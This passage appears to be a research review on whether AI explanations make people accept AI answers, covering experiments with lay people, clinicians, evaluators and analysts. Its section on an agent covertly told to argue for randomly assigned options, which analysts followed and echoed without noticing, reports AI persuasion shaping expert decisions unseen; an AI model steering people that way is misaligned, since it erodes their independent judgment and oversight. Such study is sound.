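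Length didn't matter in a larger experiment, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025). The researchers asked 752 people to predict whether job candidates would be hired, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. In the first 20 cases, participants and the AI both saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which had the greatest weight in the formula that determined the right answers. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

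Participants relied less on the AI in the second set of cases, as they should have. When shown no reasoning, they agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time in the first set and 77.3% in the second. Agreement in the second set rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning (p < 0.001 for both). Participants knew the reasoning couldn't include anything about personality fit, but it still made them give up their own better-informed answers more often. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

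Chen and colleagues made the brief version by cutting the extensive one after its first complete line of argument, so it still contained a full case for the recommendation. Two further arguments for the same conclusion perhaps added little. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, included a version with no argument. The difference in tasks may also matter, because participants who can see two or three ratings have less need to judge an answer by how thorough its explanation looks.

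The tone of an explanation can matter as much as a flaw in it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Some rationales contained a mistake but led to the same answer as the sound ones. One placed Miami in California and still concluded that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. Tone had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the rationale ended with a confident sentence and 84% when it ended with a hesitant one. High acceptance despite a flawed rationale isn't necessarily a failure, because many people already know facts like where Miami is.

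### Looking for errors in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and participants said whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

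| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

So people can find many errors when told to look. They are much worse at noticing what is missing, such as the refund left out of the invented reasoning trace for the kettle review. Missing steps and facts were also the most common errors Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict.

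The moral questions in this experiment often had no clear right answer, but the result suggests that people are least likely to notice a wrong answer when its explanation is consistent and only leaves something out. Such reasoning can look sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a small study of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, six participants who had accepted a wrong outcome said the process had seemed reasonable.

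Rearranging the reasoning doesn't obviously solve this. Lim and colleagues compared six ways of presenting it and found that people preferred it organised as a plan or broken into subproblems, but plain step-by-step traces were better for checking. The preferred formats led people to report more errors in correct reasoning, and people trusted these formats highly but showed little willingness to verify them.

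### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Most of these experiments found that prose makes people more confident in an AI or more willing to follow it. In experiments with large samples that measured acceptance, the effect was usually modest, at about four points in the second half of the hiring experiment and about five for correct advice on used cars. The main exception is the staged puzzle experiment, where confidence rose but acceptance didn't.

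The experiments had conflicting results on whether people also get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The exploratory results on graded persuasion suggest that they get worse, the used-car results are compatible with a small change in either direction, and the exam results of Palod and colleagues tend towards an improvement but are very imprecise. Only the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues found a large improvement on both right and wrong answers, but it had 20 people per group and four wrong answers. That experiment would be worth repeating with more questions and two versions of the explanation, one covering every option and one arguing only for the AI's choice.

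## Why people accept an explanation without testing it

People can find many of the errors in an explanation when told to look, as the experiment by Park and colleagues showed, but they often don't look unprompted. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

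These people were paying some attention to the task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided fastest did no worse than the others. But the AI agreed with the participant's first choice in every case where the hidden instruction appeared, so they had little reason to read on. Throughout the experiment, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them.

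Checking an explanation takes effort, so skipping it can be sensible. But skipping can't be the whole reason explanations raise acceptance, because an explanation nobody reads should have no effect unless its mere presence makes people more likely to accept the answer.

### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after they had to explain or imagine how it might be. Koehler argues that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Whether or not the claim is true, this changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what else they look for, at the expense of the alternatives.

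*The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) describes one such experiment, in which people explained why risk-takers make better firefighters and then believed more strongly in the connection. *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?* (Handley-Miner and Young, 2024) reports three studies with 476 people, who rated how likely claims such as science headlines were to be true. People believed a claim more after trying to explain it than after reading it, retyping it or writing down any thoughts about it. The last comparison suggests that the increase doesn't come just from thinking about the claim for longer.

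People in these experiments made up their own explanations, whereas users of an AI system read the system's. Koehler's account should still apply if reading an argument means going along with its conclusion for a while. Someone who reads why the kettle review is positive may see it as positive while reading. That seems likely with a written rationale, but less so with a few coloured words. Tešić and Hahn found that people became more confident in a claim when someone else gave them an explanation for it, but suggest an additional reason for this effect.

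### An explanation as a sign of competence

When someone explains a claim, listeners also learn something about the speaker. In two experiments, Tešić and Hahn found that giving an explanation made the explainer seem more reliable, which partly explained why listeners became more confident in the claim. In another, an explanation raised confidence more when the explainer's reliability was low than when it was high. If that also holds for AI systems, explanations will add most to the credibility of systems people would otherwise doubt.

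A more direct test uses an explanation with no content. In a 1970s experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason. When she added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when she said she was in a rush.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people who saw a real explanation chose the salad, as did four of the ten who saw an empty one. None of the ten who saw no explanation chose it. Both groups that saw an explanation also reported more trust in the app.

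With ten people per group, this difference between none and four could easily be due to chance (about 9% by an exact test). The empty explanation also promised the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", while the version without explanations apparently made no such promise. All four people who chose the salad in the empty-explanation group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the word "since".

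Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, used a larger sample and explanations that were visibly bad. They asked 300 people to rate ten health claims from certainly false to certainly true, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion or discuss cats when the claim was about humans. A third saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. Averaged over the ten claims, the results were:

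| Shown to participants | Moved towards the verdict | Crossed to the verdict's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Verdict and implausible explanation | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35.2% |

Implausible explanations had almost no effect on acceptance, which suggests that the mere presence of an explanation doesn't raise it. Of the people who saw them, 42% complained about their quality. Plausible explanations did persuade people. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, the majority was right about three of the five claims the AI got wrong. Plausible explanations turned the majority to the wrong answer on all three, implausible ones on one, and verdicts without explanations on none.

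Going by the paper's numbering of the claims, plausible explanations raised the share of people who moved towards a wrong verdict from 55% to 72%, and the share who moved towards a right one only from 60% to 66%. These increases may not be directly comparable, because the right and wrong verdicts concerned different claims and people who already agree with a verdict have less room to move towards it.

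Bad explanations can also make people doubt a system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who saw bogus explanations followed the AI less but said they trusted it more, although only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the trust questionnaire.

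Most of these results make sense if readers take an explanation as a sign of competence until they notice something wrong with it. The random heatmaps in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment and the nutrition app's empty reasons had no obvious flaw, whereas an explanation about cats does. If this is right, readers mainly check whether an explanation looks like an explanation.

### Fluency and the feeling of understanding

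An explanation usually gives people a sense of understanding, but Tešić and Hahn cite Trout's warning that they may not actually understand any more than before. The ancient physician Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile, and the explanation was wrong however satisfying he found it. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, people usually felt that a one-sided rationale showed them how the AI had reached its answer, though the rationale could not have shown this.

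Showing that this feeling causes people to accept answers is harder, because an experiment would have to change the feeling without changing the information. The dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues comes fairly close. It showed people how each fact about a student influenced the AI's prediction, and presented this same information as colours in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. When the AI disagreed with people's first choice, their odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and about 5 times as high with the chart. Colours had no clear effect.

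Participants with no experience of AI who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.1. The researchers examined this small subgroup after the fact and report no test of the difference. People also spent longer on the text, so they may have taken in more of the same information.

Explanations from other people work better. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, paid people to answer 15 financial questions, such as whether actively managed funds outperform passive ones after fees, and to record their reasons. Other participants answered the same questions, then learned one speaker's answer and, in half of the cases, also heard the explanation. When the listener was wrong and the speaker right, the explanation raised the share of listeners who switched from 42.8% to 55.8%. When the listener was right and the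 speaker wrong, the share barely changed (23.1% without the explanation and 22.9% with it). The explanation therefore raised d′, a measure of how well listeners distinguished right answers from wrong ones, from 0.55 to 0.89.

About 56% of the explanations for right answers gave a sound argument, compared with 5% of those for wrong answers, so a sound argument was strong evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of nearly 12). Yet the quality of the arguments accounted for at most a quarter of the difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers. Their detail, organisation and nuance accounted for about 60% of it.

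Listeners seem to have relied heavily on richness, and this worked because people who knew the right answer had more to say. A language model can write a rich explanation for almost any answer, so relying on richness would make people more willing to accept its answers without helping them tell which are right. Graeber and colleagues warn that when speakers have a reason to persuade, richer explanations may be no more likely to be true, or may even be more likely to be false.

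### Looking at the explanation instead of the case

Reading an explanation may also take time away from examining the case. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, as they used a tool that suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each participant used one version without explanations and another with a few words under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

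With explanations, the median share of looking time that people gave to the plan fell from 71% to 64%, and the share they gave to the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%. Adding text to one part of a screen will naturally draw some attention there, but people didn't simply take longer to read it. On average they looked at the screen's main areas for about 162 seconds in both versions, spending 14 seconds more on the suggestions and 20 seconds less on the plan. (The changes in seconds were less consistent than the changes in shares.)

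Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and served as reassurance. They may be right, but acceptance hardly changed, from 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations to 4.50 with them. The results also don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so they don't show whether looking less at the plan made people miss anything. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" knows which shift to check and may need less time to check it. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment likewise said they used highlights to read faster. People are most likely to miss a mistake when the sign of it is somewhere the explanation doesn't mention, like the refund in the kettle review.

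### The effect of the answer alone

Much of people's apparent trust in explanations may be a response to the answer itself. In the health-claim experiment, the verdict alone swayed more than half of the participants, and adding a plausible explanation raised that share by about 11 percentage points.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of short wrong AI answers without varying their explanations. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could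 ask the AI.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants also had money at stake: they gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The share of wrong answers here is what remains after the other two:

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
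| AI's answer shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI's answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without money at stake, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. Of these, 34 came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 20 from people who would have been right. In an earlier experiment, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. People evidently don't need a fluent explanation to feel that they know something.

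Putting money at stake helped a little. It doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answers, and in the two experiments where people could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked less often (in one, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). But the AI reduced "I don't know" responses by about as much with money at stake as without. Under the payment rule, people who saw the AI's answers lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

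The experiment can't show whether money made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because almost all of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who distrusted every answer would do about as well as someone who learned to spot the wrong ones. The drop in requests for advice looks more like general suspicion. If the AI had usually been right, the same suspicion could have lowered accuracy.

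### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. A designer can delay an AI's advice or require people to commit to an answer before they see it.

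*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such procedures with two ordinary displays of answers and explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The procedures significantly reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger, on average, for people high in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

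People in that experiment may have overrelied on the AI less because they got better at telling good advice from bad, or only because they accepted less advice overall. A randomised trial with trainee teachers at a Chinese university in 2026 is easier to interpret, because it tested people on both good and misleading advice. The researchers assigned 240 people to three groups. One group recorded their own judgement of each classroom scenario before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations matched the experts' choice of teaching plan and reason, and the other six were misleading. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the experts'.

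When the recommendation was misleading, people who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 1.41 to 2.59). When it was good, they had 0.82 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance (0.60 to 1.13).

These results suggest that judging first helped people tell good recommendations from misleading ones. It multiplied the odds of completely copying a misleading recommendation by 0.40 (0.30 to 0.55). For good recommendations, where a correct answer was one that matched the AI's, it multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.82. If people had only raised their threshold for acceptance, the two factors should have been about the same. The difference corresponds to a gain in discrimination (d′) of roughly 0.4. The trial used one fixed set of scenarios at one university, so the gain could be quite different elsewhere.

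People may have made this gain without testing the AI's reasoning more carefully. Someone who has already worked out the right plan can reject a misleading one because it differs from their own, without examining the argument for it. Judging first preserves this independent evidence, so it should help most when people can do the task reasonably well themselves. It offers much less to people like those in the exam experiment, who could rarely solve the problems.

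Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. In the dropout experiment, Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people took to make their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. They point out that this could reduce overreliance but also increase under-reliance. Even after answering first themselves, participants followed the AI in 34% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right, and in only 48% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong.

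Procedures that force people to think have failed in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such procedures didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on language-model errors in which procedures such as reading the material first may have made people more likely to follow the model. The two results on need for cognition suggest that people who dislike thinking hard make less use of the chance to think that these procedures give them.

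## Studies of professionals and pooled results across experiments

Most participants so far were online workers or students judging reviews, puzzles or exam questions. Professionals know their subject, so they may see flaws that others would miss, and they have more reason to care about the outcome. But they may also be busier, and glad to be given a reason to accept an answer.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

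MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that tackle social problems. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real proposals from a 2024 MIT Solve competition on health equity. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 72 of the evaluators were experts connected with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were volunteers from a wider community. They did the first round of screening, which decides only whether a proposal is good enough for a closer look.

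The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: working without AI, seeing a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, and seeing the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators followed a list of criteria, some objective (matters of fact) and others subjective. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal, it named the failed criterion.

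In the earlier version, evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than evaluators without it. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. When GPT-4 recommended failing it on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way, so expertise gave no obvious protection. The rationale may have mattered only for subjective failures because evaluators can check whether a proposal meets a factual requirement but can't look up whether its idea is weak.

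The 2025 conference version instead reports that, overall, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. The researchers link this to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria.

It is harder to judge whether the evaluators decided well, because no one knows which proposals would have succeeded. A decision counts as correct if it agrees with a panel of experts, so rejecting a proposal that the panel would have advanced is a false negative even if the project would have failed. Comparing the three conditions is still fair, because the researchers used the same panel for all of them. But if the panel and GPT-4 shared preferences, following GPT-4 would look better than it was, and if the panel favored unusual ideas, rejecting them would look worse than it was.

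The reported effect on decision quality changed between versions of the paper. In the conference version, both AI groups did better than evaluators without AI, and adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version, bare recommendations improved decision quality but recommendations with rationales did not, even though evaluators complied with them more. This doesn't establish that rationales made decisions worse than bare recommendations did, because one group can differ significantly from the evaluators without AI and another fail to, even when the two groups hardly differ from each other.

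According to Wright, evaluators with rationales disproportionately followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject, which substantially increased the number of proposals they wrongly turned down. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, adds that these evaluators advanced fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected. The rationales therefore raised acceptance of recommendations to reject both when they were right and when they were wrong. An evaluator could produce that pattern just by rejecting more proposals, without getting any better at telling good ones from bad.

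Okoone also reports that agreement with GPT-4 was 54% among evaluators who never saw its recommendations and roughly 75% in both AI conditions. If these figures are correct, the recommendation alone accounts for nearly all of the roughly 21-point rise, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations evaluators followed. This fits the earlier version, where the rationale mattered only for one kind of rejection, better than it fits a general rise in compliance.

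In a first round of screening, wrongly rejecting a good proposal is usually more serious than passing a weak one, because the weak one will be reviewed again. A bank screening payments for fraud might consider wrongly approving a payment the worse mistake, and welcome an explanation that makes its staff more cautious.

According to the newest version, the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which an evaluator notices a bad recommendation and rejects it. But in the earlier version's mouse-tracking data, evaluators who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale. They may have used the rationale to scrutinise the recommendation, or they may have already disagreed and looked for grounds to overrule it, and mouse clicks can't distinguish between these explanations.

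### Doctors and image explanations

People propose explanations as a safeguard most often in medicine. In an early study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all in the United States, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

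Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model, and some with a biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The heatmaps were supposed to make clinicians suspicious of the biased model when it highlighted something irrelevant to the lungs.

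| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Both columns are measured against the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The biased model did a lot of harm, and the explanations recovered only about 2 points of the loss, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This isn't evidence that heatmaps persuade, since both changes are in the favourable direction. Clinicians may have got little out of the heatmaps, because a heatmap over an X-ray leaves the reader to work out what the model saw in the marked area and why it should matter.

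Clinicians treating sepsis responded to AI recommendations in a way that counting acceptances can miss. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors often disagree about how to treat it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while deciding on treatments for real patient cases. The recommendations came from AI Clinician, a model that chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, with five possible levels of each.

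Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions and made the AI seem more useful to them, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with it. Some clinicians ignored every recommendation, some relied on part of each one, and others accepted or rejected each one as a whole. A fourth group "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. A doctor who gives the recommended fluids but holds off on the drug has neither accepted nor rejected the AI's answer. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a fairly large change in agreement, and since nobody knew the best treatment, it can't show whether such a change would have been good.

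Chanda and colleagues (2024) found a similar result among dermatologists in a skin cancer study, one of those whose data Berger and colleagues later reanalysed. In three phases, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images of skin lesions (one a repeat) as melanoma or harmless moles. They had no AI in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw an explanation that named the suspicious features and showed where they were. The explanations raised the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but hardly changed their accuracy. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so some of the extra confidence could have come from seeing the lesions for the third time.

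### Doctors and written explanations

These explanations were mostly pictures. Two studies published in 2026 gave doctors prose from language models, and they disagree about whether it helps.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats of model output for written descriptions of radiology cases. According to the abstract listed by MCML, a machine learning research centre in Munich, physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw its output without an explanation (p = 0.040) and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses (p = 0.004). The advantage held for general and specialised radiologists and for easy and difficult cases.

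The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors. It may have, but persuasion alone could produce a rise of this size. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and physicians who reject a wrong diagnosis find the correct diagnosis in half of those cases. If they accepted both right and wrong diagnoses 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 7 points. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong diagnoses would show whether physicians got better at spotting errors or just accepted more of the model's answers.

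The other study, *Divergent Impacts of Explainable AI for Dermatological Diagnosis on Clinicians versus Lay People* (Xu et al., 2026), does separate them, at least for lay people. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. Participants saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or prose from a language model.

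DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports results for lay people judging whether a mole was cancerous. When the AI was right, people given written explanations were 13.4% more accurate than on their own, a bigger gain than with the prediction alone or with similar images. When it was wrong, they were 21.1% less accurate, compared with 14.6% less for the prediction alone. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong gave the same answer as the AI. If the percentages are percentage points, the written explanations therefore added 6.5 points of overreliance to what the prediction alone caused.

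Many of the explanations relied on features that were ambiguous or hard to see in the image, which a lay person would struggle to dispute. The explanations also made people more confident in wrong answers.

The physicians were harder to persuade. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Written explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, the persuasive effect is much weaker in people with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

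Expertise probably protects people to some extent, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the two groups did different tasks. As MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes, the physicians had to list the diseases that might explain an image, which is much harder than deciding whether a mole is cancerous. Their overall accuracy also doesn't show how they responded to the AI's mistakes. If the explanations made them more critical, they could have rejected more of its right answers along with the wrong ones, which would also produce a smaller gain.

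At MIT Solve, experts and volunteers showed no visible difference in how much they followed the rationales. One possible reason is that people screening new ideas have only their opinions to weigh against the text, and an argument can sway those more easily than a doctor's trained judgment of a skin lesion.

### An agent that argued for a random side

Anthropic ran a trial in 2026 on decisions of that kind, where an expert has to choose between two reasonable options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to work out what an advisory programme had done for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or close the programme. The analysts all had experience estimating causes and effects from data, and they spent about an hour on the task with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

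Before reaching a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices about method, which are listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Another was whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify anything, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

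On the four choices of method, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time. However, the analyst and the agent rarely both had worked-out positions. In 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

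The agent's side had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the choices of method also mattered for the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned sides alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A supervisor who asked them to explain their work would therefore have heard a competent justification but learned little about its source.

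These results bear only indirectly on whether explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers, because both options were defensible by design and nobody who followed the agent made a mistake. But suppose a critic is sure that one option in each pair is worse. Because the agent's choice was assigned at random, it argued for the worse option about half of the time, whichever options the critic prefers. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time on average. Even if they always followed it when it argued for the better option, they must have followed it in at least 72% of the cases where it argued for the worse one. That figure might be lower if one option were plainly wrong, since the analysts would then have had an error to notice.

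The trial also had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments. The 86% combines the effects of the bare suggestion, the arguments for it, and the convenience of letting the agent carry on with the work. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, short answers were enough to sway most people. The fact that people repeated the agent's arguments doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them. People who had gone along with the agent for convenience would also need a reason when asked for one, and the agent had supplied it.

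Herdağdelen and colleagues explicitly instructed the agent to take a side, and they used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. However, the agent also showed a preference when it did the task with no assigned side, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts at many different firms could therefore make the same choices while believing they had decided independently.

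### Averages across experiments

Because these results vary so much, it helps to know the average effect. A meta-analysis estimates this by combining the results of many experiments. It can also test whether a feature of the experiments, called a moderator, is associated with larger or smaller effects.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as most experiments on explanations do.

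Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence were a significant moderator, so there is no sign that explanations generally help a person and an AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. This is a fairly blunt test, though, because experiments with explanations may also have harder tasks or more accurate AIs than experiments without them, and those differences would also affect the comparison.

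Schemmer and colleagues (2022) addressed the question more directly in an earlier and smaller study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people performed better with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone, but no better than when the AI gave answers without explanations. This matches what Bansal and colleagues found in their experiment, and most of the results from professionals above.

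Neither result means that explanations have no effect, because both meta-analyses are about overall performance, where gains on the AI's right answers can hide losses on its wrong ones. The results for lay people in the skin study make a good illustration. With a written explanation, they gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same while the AI's accuracy varied, the overall change in their accuracy would be:

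| AI's accuracy | Overall change in people's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | −3.9 points |
| 61% | about 0 |
| 80% | +6.5 points |
| 90% | +10.0 points |

People behave identically in all four rows, but a researcher who tested an AI with 61% accuracy would report no effect, while one who tested an AI with 90% accuracy would report a large benefit. A meta-analysis that weighted the first and third rows equally would give an average improvement of 1.3 points, which matches neither experiment's result.

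The table compares people who have a prediction and an explanation with people who have no AI. The effect of the explanation alone is even harder to detect. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a 1.6-point increase in acceptance of right answers would cancel out the explanation's 6.5-point increase in acceptance of wrong ones, and even a very large meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show no effect.

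Researchers can fix this by using the individual decisions to separate right answers from wrong ones before combining results, much as Berger and colleagues did in their reanalysis. Even then, an average over different kinds of explanation can hide differences between them, such as the one Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found between pictures of similar plates and lists of ingredients.

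## Explanations that make an answer quick to check

Most of the explanations described so far defend an AI's answer or show what influenced it, but leave the reader to work out whether it is right. Fok and Weld argue that this is why such explanations rarely help. In their theory, an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer.

### Solving a maze and checking a path

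In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI says whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. Solving it means following corridors into dead ends and going back, and in a maze of 50 by 50 cells the person may have to visit all 2,500. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes 200 steps for a path of 200 cells.

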